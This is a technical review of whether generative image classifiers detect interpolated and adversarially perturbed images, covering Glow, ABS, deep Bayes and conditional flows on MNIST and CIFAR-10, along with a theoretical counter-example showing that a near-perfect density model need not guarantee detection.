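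*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* repeated an earlier test of whether likelihood could separate real CIFAR-10 test images from interpolations between them. It included more models and also used the largest class probability as a score. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) added a newer energy-based model, CDRL, to the comparison. In the table, an AUC above 0.5 means that real images tend to score higher than interpolated ones.

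| Model | AUC using likelihood | AUC using largest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Glow | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Glow without labels | 0.51 to 0.59 | – |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.71 | – |
| Energy-based model of Du and Mordatch | 0.70 | 0.69 (class-conditional version) |
| JEM | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| CDRL | 0.75 | – |
| Wide-ResNet (discriminative) | – | 0.77 |

The class-conditional Glow broadly reproduces the finding of Fetaya and colleagues, since it tended to assign slightly higher likelihoods to interpolated images than to real ones (AUC 0.45). Glow also did worse than PixelCNN++ and the energy-based models, which supports the idea that flows have an additional weakness. But even with an AUC of 0.75, an interpolated image receives a higher likelihood than a real one in a quarter of random comparisons.

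The MNIST model is also a flow, and its likelihood falls between classes, so bridges between clusters cannot explain the whole difference between the datasets. Blends of natural photographs don't always get a high likelihood either. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) found that a score-based model on CIFAR-10 gives blends a lower likelihood than the original images.

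### Would the posterior flag the blends?

A blend with a high likelihood would do less harm if the posterior were evenly split, because the classifier could then decline to answer. The CIFAR-10 results don't settle whether the posterior is split this way. Fetaya and colleagues report that the average class probabilities change very smoothly from one class to the other, which suggests that the model is uncertain in the middle, but they also describe "high confidence classification" of ambiguous images.

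Both descriptions can be true, because an average over pairs doesn't show what happens on each path. Suppose the model is always certain and switches abruptly from the first class to the second. If the switching points are uniformly distributed between t = 0 and t = 1 across pairs, the average probability of the second class equals t, so it rises smoothly. At the midpoint the average is 0.5 for each class, although no individual blend has an even posterior. A histogram of the largest class probability at t = 0.5 would distinguish this case from real uncertainty.

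The Gaussian illustration suggests that confident answers should be common for images between two classes. With two means 5.2 apart, the average log-odds change linearly from about −13.5 to +13.5 nats along the path from a sample of one class to a sample of the other. The leading class has a posterior below 90% only where the log-odds are within 2.2 nats of zero, which is about 16% of the path. On the rest of the path, the classifier would give one class at least 90%, even though the image still contains a visible share of the other.

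On this test, modelling the whole image gave no clear advantage in detecting interpolated images. In the class-conditional Glow, the largest class probability was a better score than likelihood, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.45, but it still missed many of these images. The best AUC from class probabilities, 0.77, came from the Wide-ResNet, an ordinary discriminative network. This was higher than the AUC from the likelihood of any generative model in the table, though only marginally higher than CDRL's.

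A classifier should not necessarily be uncertain about every equal blend of two images, because the blend may resemble one class more than the other. In one experiment from *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), 81 participants saw pixel blends of CIFAR-10 images, were told the two classes in each, and estimated the proportions. The median estimate for equal blends was close to even, but individual images could differ greatly. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. A classifier that confidently labelled the bird-cat blend "bird" would agree with human judgement.

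In another experiment, 70 participants chose the most evenly balanced image from a series of blends of the same two photographs. For 101 of 249 pairs, the balance point was 0.15 or more away from the true midpoint in at least one version of the task. Participants were also less sure about more even mixtures, with an average confidence of 0.63 for half-and-half blends and 0.79 for blends in which one image made up 90%. So blends are a reasonable source of ambiguous images on average, but counting a model's confident answer as an error requires human labels for that particular blend.

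### When a high likelihood is correct

A high p(x) can be correct for an image that fits two classes. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a nonzero probability under the true distribution, and they distinguish this from an invalid input, which belongs to no class. A hastily written digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is truly ambiguous, but it is still ordinary handwriting. A good density model should accept it, and the uncertainty should appear in the posterior.

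CIFAR-10 consists of photographs of single objects, so an image made by overlaying two photographs is unusual whatever their classes. Blending photographs of two different cats would produce an equally strange image, but its label would be clear. The interpolation experiment therefore tests whether the model rejects unfamiliar images at least as much as whether it rejects ambiguous ones, and the CIFAR-10 model mainly fails to detect that the blended images are unlike its training data.

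Even a perfect density model could not identify naturally ambiguous images from p(x). Weiss and colleagues examined the 300 images with the highest posterior entropy (a measure of how evenly the posterior is spread) among MNIST's 10,000 test images, and found only 18 that they considered potentially ambiguous. If ambiguous digits made up 0.2% of the data and otherwise varied as much as other digits do, their rarity would lower their log-likelihood by only about 6 nats. Log-likelihoods of photographs differ by more than a thousand nats from one image to the next, so no threshold could detect a difference that small in photographs.

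To test detection scores on true ambiguity, Weiss and colleagues used an autoencoder to generate images of digits and clothing that fit two classes. They included such images in the training data so that the ambiguous test images would not count as novel. The entropy of an ordinary classifier's posterior separated ambiguous digits from normal ones with an AUC of 0.97, and ambiguous clothing from normal clothing with 0.92. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, a common novelty score, reached only 0.62 and 0.53, although it detected clothing given to a digit classifier almost perfectly. A score that measured how unusual the network's internal activations were for the predicted class reached 0.17 and 0.16, which means that ambiguous images usually scored as less unusual than normal ones.

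These scores are not pixel likelihoods from a conditional flow, and the training data contained far more ambiguity than real datasets do, but the results show that a score can be good at detecting novelty and useless for detecting ambiguity. A fairer test of generative classifiers would use images that look natural as well as ambiguous. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) makes such images by interpolating in the internal space of an invertible network and mapping the result back to pixels. This yields, for example, a digit equally likely to be a 0 or a 7. For photographs, one could select the CIFAR-10 test images on which people disagree, using CIFAR-10H, which gives about 51 human judgements for each image.

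### Digits on photographic backgrounds

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show why likelihood falls between classes on one but not the other. Fetaya and colleagues proposed that the cause is "class-unrelated entropy", the uncertainty about an image that remains once its class is known. The average image of a class predicts most pixels well on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

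Knowing the label can remove at most 3.3 bits of uncertainty about an image on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The uncertainty that remains, which comes from the image's other details, is roughly ten times as many bits per image on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, so it can more easily hide the effect of the class.

To test the explanation, they built BG-MNIST, a dataset that replaces the black background of each digit with a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph in greyscale. The digits stay the same, so the pixels that identify the class are as informative as before. They also made versions with blurred backgrounds, using a Gaussian filter whose width controls how much fine detail it removes. The last column of the table assumes that BG-MNIST images have 1,024 values, like the padded MNIST images.

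| Dataset | Background | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Black | 99% | 1.10 | 1,126 |
| BG-MNIST-5 | Strongly blurred photograph | 99% | 1.67 | 1,710 |
| BG-MNIST-1 | Slightly blurred photograph | 99% | 3.30 | 3,379 |
| BG-MNIST-0 | Unblurred photograph | 98% | 4.58 | 4,690 |
| CIFAR-10 | – | 84% | 3.53 | 10,844 |

Accuracy hardly changed as the background became more detailed, while the number of bits per image more than quadrupled. Fetaya and colleagues repeated the interpolation experiment on the unblurred version and found the same likelihood curve as on CIFAR-10. The likelihood no longer dropped in the middle, although the model still recognised 98% of the digits.

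The BG-MNIST result rules out poor knowledge of the classes as the explanation for accepting blends. The CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 16% of test images, but the BG-MNIST model also accepts blends and misclassifies only 2%. Adding detail unrelated to the class is enough to produce the failure, even in images without colour, animals or vehicles, or thousands of input values.

The experiment doesn't clearly show how the background detail removes the drop in likelihood. The digits may still become less likely when blended, but variation in the background may hide the change. Alternatively, blending also averages the two backgrounds, and their lower contrast may raise the likelihood enough to offset the strange digits. The second explanation fits better, because random variation between backgrounds should largely cancel in an average over many pairs, yet the drop is missing from the average curve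 too. Grey strokes may also reduce the likelihood less when grey pixels are common throughout the image.

Blurring the backgrounds cannot separate these effects, because it both removes information and makes the image smoother. The published interpolation curve also covers only the unblurred version, so it does not show whether the drop returns gradually as the blur increases. A more direct control would place both digits on the same photograph, so that blending them fades only the strokes and leaves the background unchanged. If the likelihood fell, averaging the backgrounds would be the main reason it does not fall in the original experiment. If it stayed level, the flow would be insensitive to faded digits in front of a detailed background.

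Another limitation is that Fetaya and colleagues trained the BG-MNIST models with the reweighted loss, not with plain maximum likelihood. The MNIST model in the table used the same loss, so reweighting alone cannot explain the difference between them, but it may interact with the more detailed backgrounds. They also reported no adversarial attacks on BG-MNIST, so it remains untested whether adding backgrounds makes a digit classifier as easy to attack as the CIFAR-10 model or only makes it accept blends.

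## Does it reject images perturbed to fool it?

Generative classifiers do not reject natural photographs perturbed to fool them. An attack on both a conditional flow and its likelihood threshold defeated both on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, changing each colour value by less than one brightness step on average. Generative classifiers did better on handwritten digits, and one digit classifier comes with a guarantee for each image. But several of the encouraging results, on digits as well as photographs, came from attacks that were too weak to find the model's mistakes.

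### How far may the attacker change an image?

An attacker with no limits could simply swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, so evaluations set a maximum distance between the original and the altered image. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, the two usual distances are

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) and L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|.

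An L∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value but lets the attacker alter all of them at once. An L2 limit caps the overall size of the change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. On MNIST, an L2 limit of 1.5 allows two pixels to go from black to white, or all 784 to shift by about 0.05. Some studies also limit L0, the number of pixels changed.

Fetaya and colleagues gave the attacker of the CIFAR-10 flow very little room. They allowed an L2 change of only 33/255, or about 0.13, compared with 1.5 on MNIST. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 0.6 of one brightness step out of 255. The L∞ limit of 8/255, which many CIFAR-10 studies use, permits an L2 change of up to 1.74, more than 13 times as much.

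These distances only roughly match how different two images look to people. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits and asked people to label the results. They counted a digit as changed if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. An automatic procedure changed 21% of the digits at an L∞ limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Altering the images by hand raised these figures to 26% and 88%. A model that keeps its original answer on such an image counts as robust, although people would say it is wrong. One classifier was mathematically proven robust on 87% of test digits at a limit of 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-made images. High robustness on MNIST at L∞ limits of 0.3 or more is therefore not always a good thing.

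### Attackers who know about the rejection test

A classifier that can reject images needs its own definition of robustness. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) calls such a classifier robust on an image if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the perturbation limit. Rejecting the unaltered image counts as an error, because otherwise a model that rejected everything would be perfectly robust. By this standard, the CIFAR-10 flow of Fetaya and colleagues cannot be robust on more than 78.6% of test images, because its threshold rejects the rest even when they are unaltered.

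The definition is demanding because of the word "every". An attack aimed only at the classifier stops at a misclassified image, regardless of its likelihood. If the threshold rejects that image, we learn only that this image was unlikely under the model. The threshold may still accept other misclassified images nearby, and a detector-aware attack searches for those.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties researchers had thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. Researchers now commonly test detectors against attacks that take the detector into account. *USAD* (2026), for example, gives the attacker full access to both its classifier and its detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector can look effective against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker optimises against its score.

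A theoretical result also gives reason to doubt strong claims about detection. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε could use it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an image the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original image, which the detector accepts, is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and within that distance a robust detector never accepts an image and mislabels it.

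This search would take far too long with a real network, but it requires no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that data limits the robustness of classifiers more than computation does. So claiming to handle attacks of size 8/255 on 90% of CIFAR-10 images by detecting them should be as surprising as claiming to classify 90% correctly under attacks of size 4/255. The best classifiers in 2021 reached about 79% at 4/255. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers had claimed such a breakthrough.

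### Analysis by Synthesis: a success on digits

The best evidence for generative classifiers comes from Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), the MNIST model of Schott and colleagues. ABS has a variational autoencoder for each class y, whose decoder G_y turns a short code z into an image. The model treats real digits of that class as the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

A variational autoencoder normally uses a second network, the encoder, to find a suitable code for an image, but an attacker can fool that network too. Schott and colleagues used the encoder only for training. To classify a digit, ABS instead tries 8,000 random codes for each class and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score of class y is a lower bound on its log-likelihood:

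ℓ_y(x) = max over z of [ −‖x − G_y(z)‖² / 2σ² − ½‖z‖² ] + constant.

A class therefore scores well if its decoder can draw something close to the image from a fairly typical code. The class probabilities are

p(y|x) = (e^{αℓ_y(x)} + η) / Σ_c (e^{αℓ_c(x)} + η),

where α is a learned scale and η is the small constant that makes the posterior uniform when no class fits. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits is 0.9. If the other nine classes contribute nothing but η, the winning exponential is then 80 times η. An image whose best score is much lower gets a probability close to 0.1 for every class.

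The offset η worked as intended. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and tried to construct images that each model would classify with at least 90% confidence. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one (trained on attacked images) gave high confidence to unrecognisable patterns, but ABS did not. Adding the same offset to ordinary networks did not help, presumably because their scores don't measure how well an image fits a class.

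### A guarantee for each image

The Gaussian noise model also makes it possible to calculate how far an attacker must move an image before the prediction can change. Leave aside the term ½‖z‖² for the moment. The scores then depend only on the distance from the image to the closest drawing that each decoder can produce. Call this distance d_y for the correct class and d_c for a competing class. If the attacker moves the image by ε in L2, the triangle inequality says that d_y grows by at most ε and d_c shrinks by at most ε. The correct class must therefore stay ahead as long as

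d_y + ε < d_c − ε, or ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2.

The full bound allows for the code term as well, which makes it somewhat smaller, and uses whichever competing class gives the lowest value.

A flow has no such simple bound, although a flow with unit-variance Gaussians also picks the class at the smallest distance. ABS measures distance between pixels, in the same units as the attacker's limit. The flow measures distance in latent space, after many layers that can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in latent space.

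Averaged over the MNIST test set, the guaranteed distance was 0.69. For Binary ABS, a variant that first rounds every pixel to black or white, it was 0.60. An earlier method based on adversarial training had guaranteed an average of 0.48. The calculation assumes that the search finds each competing class's closest drawing. If it misses, d_c is too large, and so is the guaranteed distance. Schott and colleagues thought their estimates were very tight, because the codes have few dimensions and the search starts from many random points.

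### How robust was ABS in practice?

A guarantee only gives a distance within which attacks must fail. To find where they begin to succeed, Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each model and kept the smallest successful change for each digit. In the table, the first number in each pair is the median of these changes, and the second is the model's accuracy when the attacker must stay within the limit at the top of the column.

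| Model | Accuracy without attack | L2, limit 1.5 | L∞, limit 0.3 | L0, limit 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
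| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS was by far the most robust model in L2, the distance on which its noise model is built. In L∞ it kept only 8% of its accuracy at a limit of 0.3. That is less surprising given that a change of 0.3 to every pixel has an L2 length of 8.4, several times the median of 2.3 that was enough to fool the model. Binary ABS did well in L∞, but so did an ordinary network with rounded pixels, so much of the gain comes from the rounding rather than from modelling the image. The adversarially trained network kept the most accuracy at 0.3, the limit it was trained for, but Binary ABS would have kept much more than it at 0.35.

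The altered digits that fooled ABS were usually close to the point where a person would also hesitate between the two classes, while those that fooled the ordinary network looked almost unchanged.

Schott and colleagues acknowledged that ABS might have an unfair advantage, because it runs a search for every image and an attacker cannot compute its gradients directly. They estimated gradients numerically, added attacks that need no gradients, and designed one specifically for the structure of ABS. Even so, every attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that would fool the model. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) copies the ABS results instead of repeating the attacks, and describes them as an upper bound on the model's robustness. For a typical digit, the smallest L2 change that would fool ABS probably lies between the guaranteed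 0.69 and the measured 2.3.

The table measures how often ABS classifies attacked images correctly when it cannot reject any, so it does not show how well ABS would detect them. Tramèr also proved the converse of his theorem, so a model that classifies 80% of digits robustly at 1.5 could in principle be used as a detector that is robust on 80% at 3.0. The detector would have to reject every image whose label could change within 1.5, and checking this is again impractical. ABS also did poorly on photographs, classifying only 54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly in a preliminary experiment.

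### Deep Bayes: from digits to airplanes and frogs

Li and colleagues tested rejection more directly. In their deep Bayes classifiers, all classes share one variational autoencoder, and the four generative versions differ in how they connect the image x, the label y and the code z. The version that resisted attacks best, GBZ, has the form

p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z).

Here the label and the image both depend on the code, and the label can influence the image only through the code. Another version, GBY, draws the label first, then the code, then the image. The classifier estimates p(x,y) for each class by averaging over ten random codes, which is much faster than the search in ABS. For comparison, Li and colleagues built three discriminative versions from the same parts.

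In the main experiments, the attacker could compute gradients through the classifier but did not know about the rejection rules. Li and colleagues set each rule's threshold to reject 5% of clean training images, then measured the share of successful attacks each rule rejected.

On MNIST, the results agreed with the off-manifold conjecture. The marginal and logit rules caught attacks with L∞ changes of 0.3 or more, which visibly distort the digits. An L2 attack that minimizes the change needed to fool the classifier often produced digits between two classes, such as a 4 that could pass for a 9. The divergence rule caught more than 95% of the L2 attack's images.

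Li and colleagues had hoped the rules would complement each other in this way, but the 95% is partly due to the kind of attack used. An attack that minimises the change to the image ends just past the decision boundary, where the two leading classes have almost equal probability. An attacker who knew about the divergence rule would have a reason to go further past the boundary. The rule worked equally well for the discriminative versions, so modelling the image gave no advantage here.

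For photographs, Li and colleagues simplified the task because two of their generative versions classified fewer than half of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They used only airplanes and frogs, on which the generative versions reached 89% to 92% accuracy and the discriminative ones 95% to 97%. The generative versions were harder to fool, but the marginal and logit rules failed to detect successful attacks with an L∞ change of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, a change people can easily see. Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was the noise model, which compares images pixel by pixel and suits photographs poorly.

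They therefore also trained deep Bayes on the internal features of VGG16, a discriminative network that classifies 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. This version classified images from all ten classes with about 88% to 93% accuracy. It resisted attacks better than VGG16 alone, and the logit rule detected more attacks on it than on the pixel model.

An appendix reports results for attacks designed both to fool the classifier and to pass the rejection test. The table shows the results for GBZ on MNIST, with an L∞ limit of 0.2 and the logit rule as the detector. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

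| Effort spent on passing the test | Accuracy under attack | Share of successful attacks detected | Images fooled and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| Low | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| Medium | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| High | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues emphasised that the harder the attacker tried to pass the test, the more often the classifier gave the right answer, and they concluded that this attack could not break both the classifier and the test at once. The last column supports a weaker conclusion, because undetected errors rose from 6% to 22% when the attacker balanced fooling the classifier against passing the test. The experiment with an attacker unaware of the test had therefore missed most of these errors. An attacker who could choose the best setting for each digit would do at least as well.

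The trade-off gave little protection on airplanes and frogs. At a limit of 0.1, accuracy fell to about 60% for GBZ and 30% for GBY, while the logit rule detected only around 6% and 1% of the attacks, respectively. Roughly a third of the images therefore fooled GBZ without being detected, and about 70% fooled GBY. The results hardly changed with the amount of effort put into passing the test. Li and colleagues conjectured that the attack kept finding the same "hole", a region near the real images where the model wrongly assigns a high density.

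*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) independently re-evaluated deep Bayes and found its robustness overstated. On CIFAR-10, attacks within an L∞ limit of 8/255 defeated the version with VGG features 100% of the time. On MNIST, attacks within a limit of 0.3 succeeded with 90% probability, or 100% once the model's random sampling was fixed. The paper left open whether ABS would do any better.

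### Attacks on a conditional flow

Fetaya and colleagues attacked their reweighted and split-prior flows with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows the model's gradients to find a small L2 change, and the boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions. They ran each attack once against the classifier alone and once against the classifier and the likelihood threshold together. They used the thresholds from the interpolation experiment. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of attacks that fooled the classifier and passed the threshold, and the figure in brackets is the share that fooled the classifier, whether or not the threshold detected them.

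| Dataset | Attack | Aimed at | Reweighted flow | Split-prior flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | Classifier | 0% (100%) | 1% (100%) |
| MNIST | Boundary | Classifier | 43% (82%) | 36% (80%) |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | Classifier and threshold | 17% (100%) | 14% (100%) |
| MNIST | Boundary | Classifier and threshold | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | Classifier | 0% (97%) | 0% (0%) |
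| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | Classifier | 67% (100%) | 72% (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | Classifier and threshold | 6% (99%) | 3% (100%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | Classifier and threshold | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

The likelihood threshold looks like an excellent defence if the Carlini–Wagner attack is the only test. The attack nearly always fooled the classifier, but the threshold rejected almost every altered image. Even a version of the attack designed to evade the threshold got past it only 3% to 6% of the time on CIFAR-10.

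By contrast, 67% to 72% of the boundary attack's images on CIFAR-10 passed the threshold, even though the attack did not take the threshold into account. Of the unaltered test images, 78.6% passed, so if the attacked photographs were a typical sample, the attack made the model only slightly more likely to reject them. Whether a misclassified image had a low likelihood therefore depended on the method used to find it. When the boundary attack did take the threshold into account, it succeeded every time.

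### Why the same attack failed on digits

The detector-aware boundary attack starts from a real image of another class, which the model accepts. It then moves towards the original image in small steps, and the model must accept and misclassify the image at every step. Fetaya and colleagues proposed that this works on CIFAR-10 because the model also accepts images that lie between two classes. The interpolation experiment supports this explanation, since only the MNIST model rejected such images.

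The existence of a path between classes along which images are accepted only partly explains why the attacks succeed. If colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated photographs are about 20 apart in L2, so an equal blend is about 10 from either of them. The successful attacks ended within 0.13 of the original. So the classifier's decision boundary must pass that close to the photographs, and the likelihood must still be high there. The interpolation experiment tested neither condition. The boundary attack on the classifier alone shows that the first holds, because it fooled the CIFAR-10 model every time within the same limit.

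On MNIST, the detector-aware boundary attack failed on every digit, but many digits were still vulnerable. The simpler version of the attack, which ignores the threshold, had already produced images that fooled the reweighted flow and passed its threshold in 43% of cases, and the split-prior flow in 36%. At least that many digits therefore had an accepted but misclassified image within the limit. The simpler attack could reach these images by crossing the region of low likelihood, whereas the detector-aware attack had to stay within accepted regions. Its 0% success rate shows that the accepted regions of different digits are hard to connect, which is a weaker property than robustness.

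Another entry has no clear explanation. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack never fooled the split-prior flow when it targeted only the classifier, but fooled it 100% of the time when it also had to pass the threshold. The second task is harder, so the attack should have succeeded at least as often on the first. The search may have failed for technical reasons, or the entry may be a mistake. Fetaya and colleagues do not comment on it. Either way, the 0% result is not evidence that the split prior resists this attack.

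### What a failed attack can show

Anyone can check the altered image that a successful attack produces, so it proves that the model has a weakness. When an attack fails, a different search may still find such an image. On the CIFAR-10 flow, the detector-aware gradient attack gave an undetected error rate of 3% to 6%, but the true rate under the same limit was 100%. Schott and colleagues found a similar gap for the adversarially trained network on MNIST, where attacks that used its gradients left at least 88% of its L2 accuracy intact and the boundary attack left 37%.

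Gradient attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. They use the gradient to find the small change that will help most. If the model's output is flat, noisy or impossible to differentiate, the attack stalls even if an adversarial image lies close by, a problem known as gradient masking. An attack on both a classifier and a detector must also fool one while evading the other, and it may stall because it balances these aims poorly.

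Li and colleagues were aware of the problem and compared gradient attacks with several that don't differentiate through the model. On MNIST at an L∞ limit of 0.3, GBZ's accuracy was 30% under a gradient attack and 79% under one that estimated gradients from the model's outputs. Since exact gradients made the attack stronger, they considered gradient masking unlikely. The comparison shows that the gradients carried useful information, but it only ranks the attacks against each other, and all of them could have been weak.

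A more informative check is to raise the limit until the attack should succeed. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any MNIST digit into the same uniform grey image, so a thorough search should leave almost no correct answers. Tramèr and colleagues noted in their re-evaluation that the original attacks on deep Bayes did not bring its accuracy to zero even at this limit.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives researchers a detailed checklist but warns that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy every item on it. *Learning to Verify* recommends using varied attacks and diagnostic tests to tell real robustness from failed optimisation. More varied attacks would have made a difference here. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues had reported results similar to those Fetaya's team got with the Carlini–Wagner attack, but had not tried the boundary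 attack, which is the one that broke the CIFAR-10 flow.

The per-image guarantee of ABS is the only result for digits that does not depend on the quality of any attack. The guarantee is modest, averaging 0.69, which is less than the change from black to white in a single pixel.

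## Would a nearly perfect density model guarantee detection?

A nearly perfect density model would not guarantee detection. Fetaya and colleagues constructed two classes and a model that matches them almost exactly, yet an attacker can move nearly half of all inputs a short distance and get a confident wrong answer without lowering the likelihood. A better fit to the data may therefore not be enough to fix the failures on photographs, and a guarantee would need further assumptions about the model or the data.

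### Measuring how close a model is to the data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the standard measure of how far a model q is from the true distribution p:

KL(p‖q) = the average of log p(x,y) − log q(x,y) over inputs and labels drawn from p.

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is not symmetric. KL(p‖q) is large when the model gives too little probability to things that occur, and KL(q‖p) is large when the model gives probability to things that don't. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(p‖q), because the average of the loss −log q(x,y) equals KL(p‖q) plus a constant that depends only on the data. Fetaya and colleagues state this correctly when they discuss training but swap the two directions in the section that presents their counter-example. The swap doesn't affect the counter-example, because both divergences are small in it.

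A small KL divergence limits how often a model can be badly wrong. If the divergence is below 0.01 nats in either direction, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities p and q assign to any set of inputs differ by at most about 7 percentage points. But a small divergence does not limit how close the remaining mistakes can be to ordinary inputs.

### Why rare mistakes can be close to most inputs

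Fetaya and colleagues first give an intuitive argument for a guarantee. A good discriminative network rarely makes confident mistakes on real inputs, but the inputs that cause such mistakes may fill an enormous volume. To go undetected by a generative classifier, a misclassified input must also have high density under the model. Probability is density times volume, so a set with high density and little probability must have a small volume. An attacker who can move an input only by a distance Δ has to start within Δ of that small set, and one would expect few inputs to be that close.

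The last step fails in high dimensions. Enlarging a ball's radius by a factor of 1 + Δ multiplies its volume by (1 + Δ)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. A 10% larger radius gives 1.21 times the area in two dimensions, but 190 million times the volume in 200 dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a radius only 1% larger gives about 19 trillion times the volume. Data spread evenly over the larger ball would almost never fall inside the smaller one, yet every data point would be within a short distance of it.

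### The counter-example

Let U(a,b) be the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin is between a and b. The two classes are equally common, with densities

p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ)

p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3).

Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell around the unit ball, and nearly all of class 1 lies in a shell much further out. A tiny share of each class, λ₁ and λ₂, lies inside the ball. The model is exact for class 1. For class 0 it uses a single uniform distribution over the ball and the thin shell together:

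q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ) and q(x|1) = p(x|1).

The model's only error is the share of class 0 that it places inside the ball. The true share is λ₁, while the model's is the ball's share of the volume, (1 + Δ)^−d, which is far smaller. If λ₂ lies well below λ₁ but well above (1 + Δ)^−d, a point in the ball almost certainly belongs to class 0, but the model assigns it to class 1. The first lemma gives the two posteriors inside the ball:

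p(0|x) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂) and q(0|x) = 1 / (1 + λ₂ (1 + Δ)^d).

Two more lemmas bound the divergences, provided that λ₁ is greater than (1 + Δ)^−d:

KL(q‖p) ≤ log(1 / (1 − λ₁)) and KL(p‖q) ≤ λ₁ d log(1 + Δ).

The second bound holds because the model underestimates the log-density of class 0 inside the ball by at most d log(1 + Δ), and only the fraction λ₁ of the class that lies there contributes this error to the divergence. The log-density error grows in proportion to the dimension, while the ball's share of the volume shrinks exponentially. In a high enough dimension, λ₁ can therefore be small enough to make the divergence negligible and still be far larger than the share the model assigns to the ball.

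Proposition 1 combines these results. For any divergence ε, doubt δ and step Δ, however small, there is a dimension in which both divergences are below ε and more than a third of inputs have an undetectable adversarial neighbour within Δ. The model classifies each of these inputs correctly with confidence of at least 1 − δ. The neighbour has the same true class, but the model is equally confident that it belongs to the other class and gives it at least the median density. Further conditions are meant to exclude trivial cases, such as data packed so tightly that a step of Δ crosses the whole distribution.

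The proof needs a value of λ₁ that satisfies

((1 − δ)/δ)² / (1 + Δ)^d < λ₁ < ε / (d log(1 + Δ)).

With δ and ε both at 0.01 and a step of 0.1, such a value first exists in 175 dimensions. A step of 0.01 requires about 1,670 dimensions, still fewer than a CIFAR-10 image has.

### A case in 200 dimensions

This example uses d = 200, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.00000303. The last column of the table shows the model's log-density relative to its value in the inner shell.

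| Region | Share of the data | Share under the model | True posterior of class 0 | Model's posterior of class 0 | Log-density, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, radius below 1 | 0.015% | 0.00015% | 0.99 | 0.002 | +6.4 |
| Inner shell, 1 to 1.1 | 49.985% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Outer shell, 2 to 3 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | −201 |

The divergences are about 0.0015 nats from data to model and 0.00015 nats from model to data. Over 200 dimensions, the first is about 0.00001 bits per dimension, far too small to show up in published comparisons of density models. Test accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because the model is wrong only in the ball and would make one or two mistakes on 10,000 test inputs.

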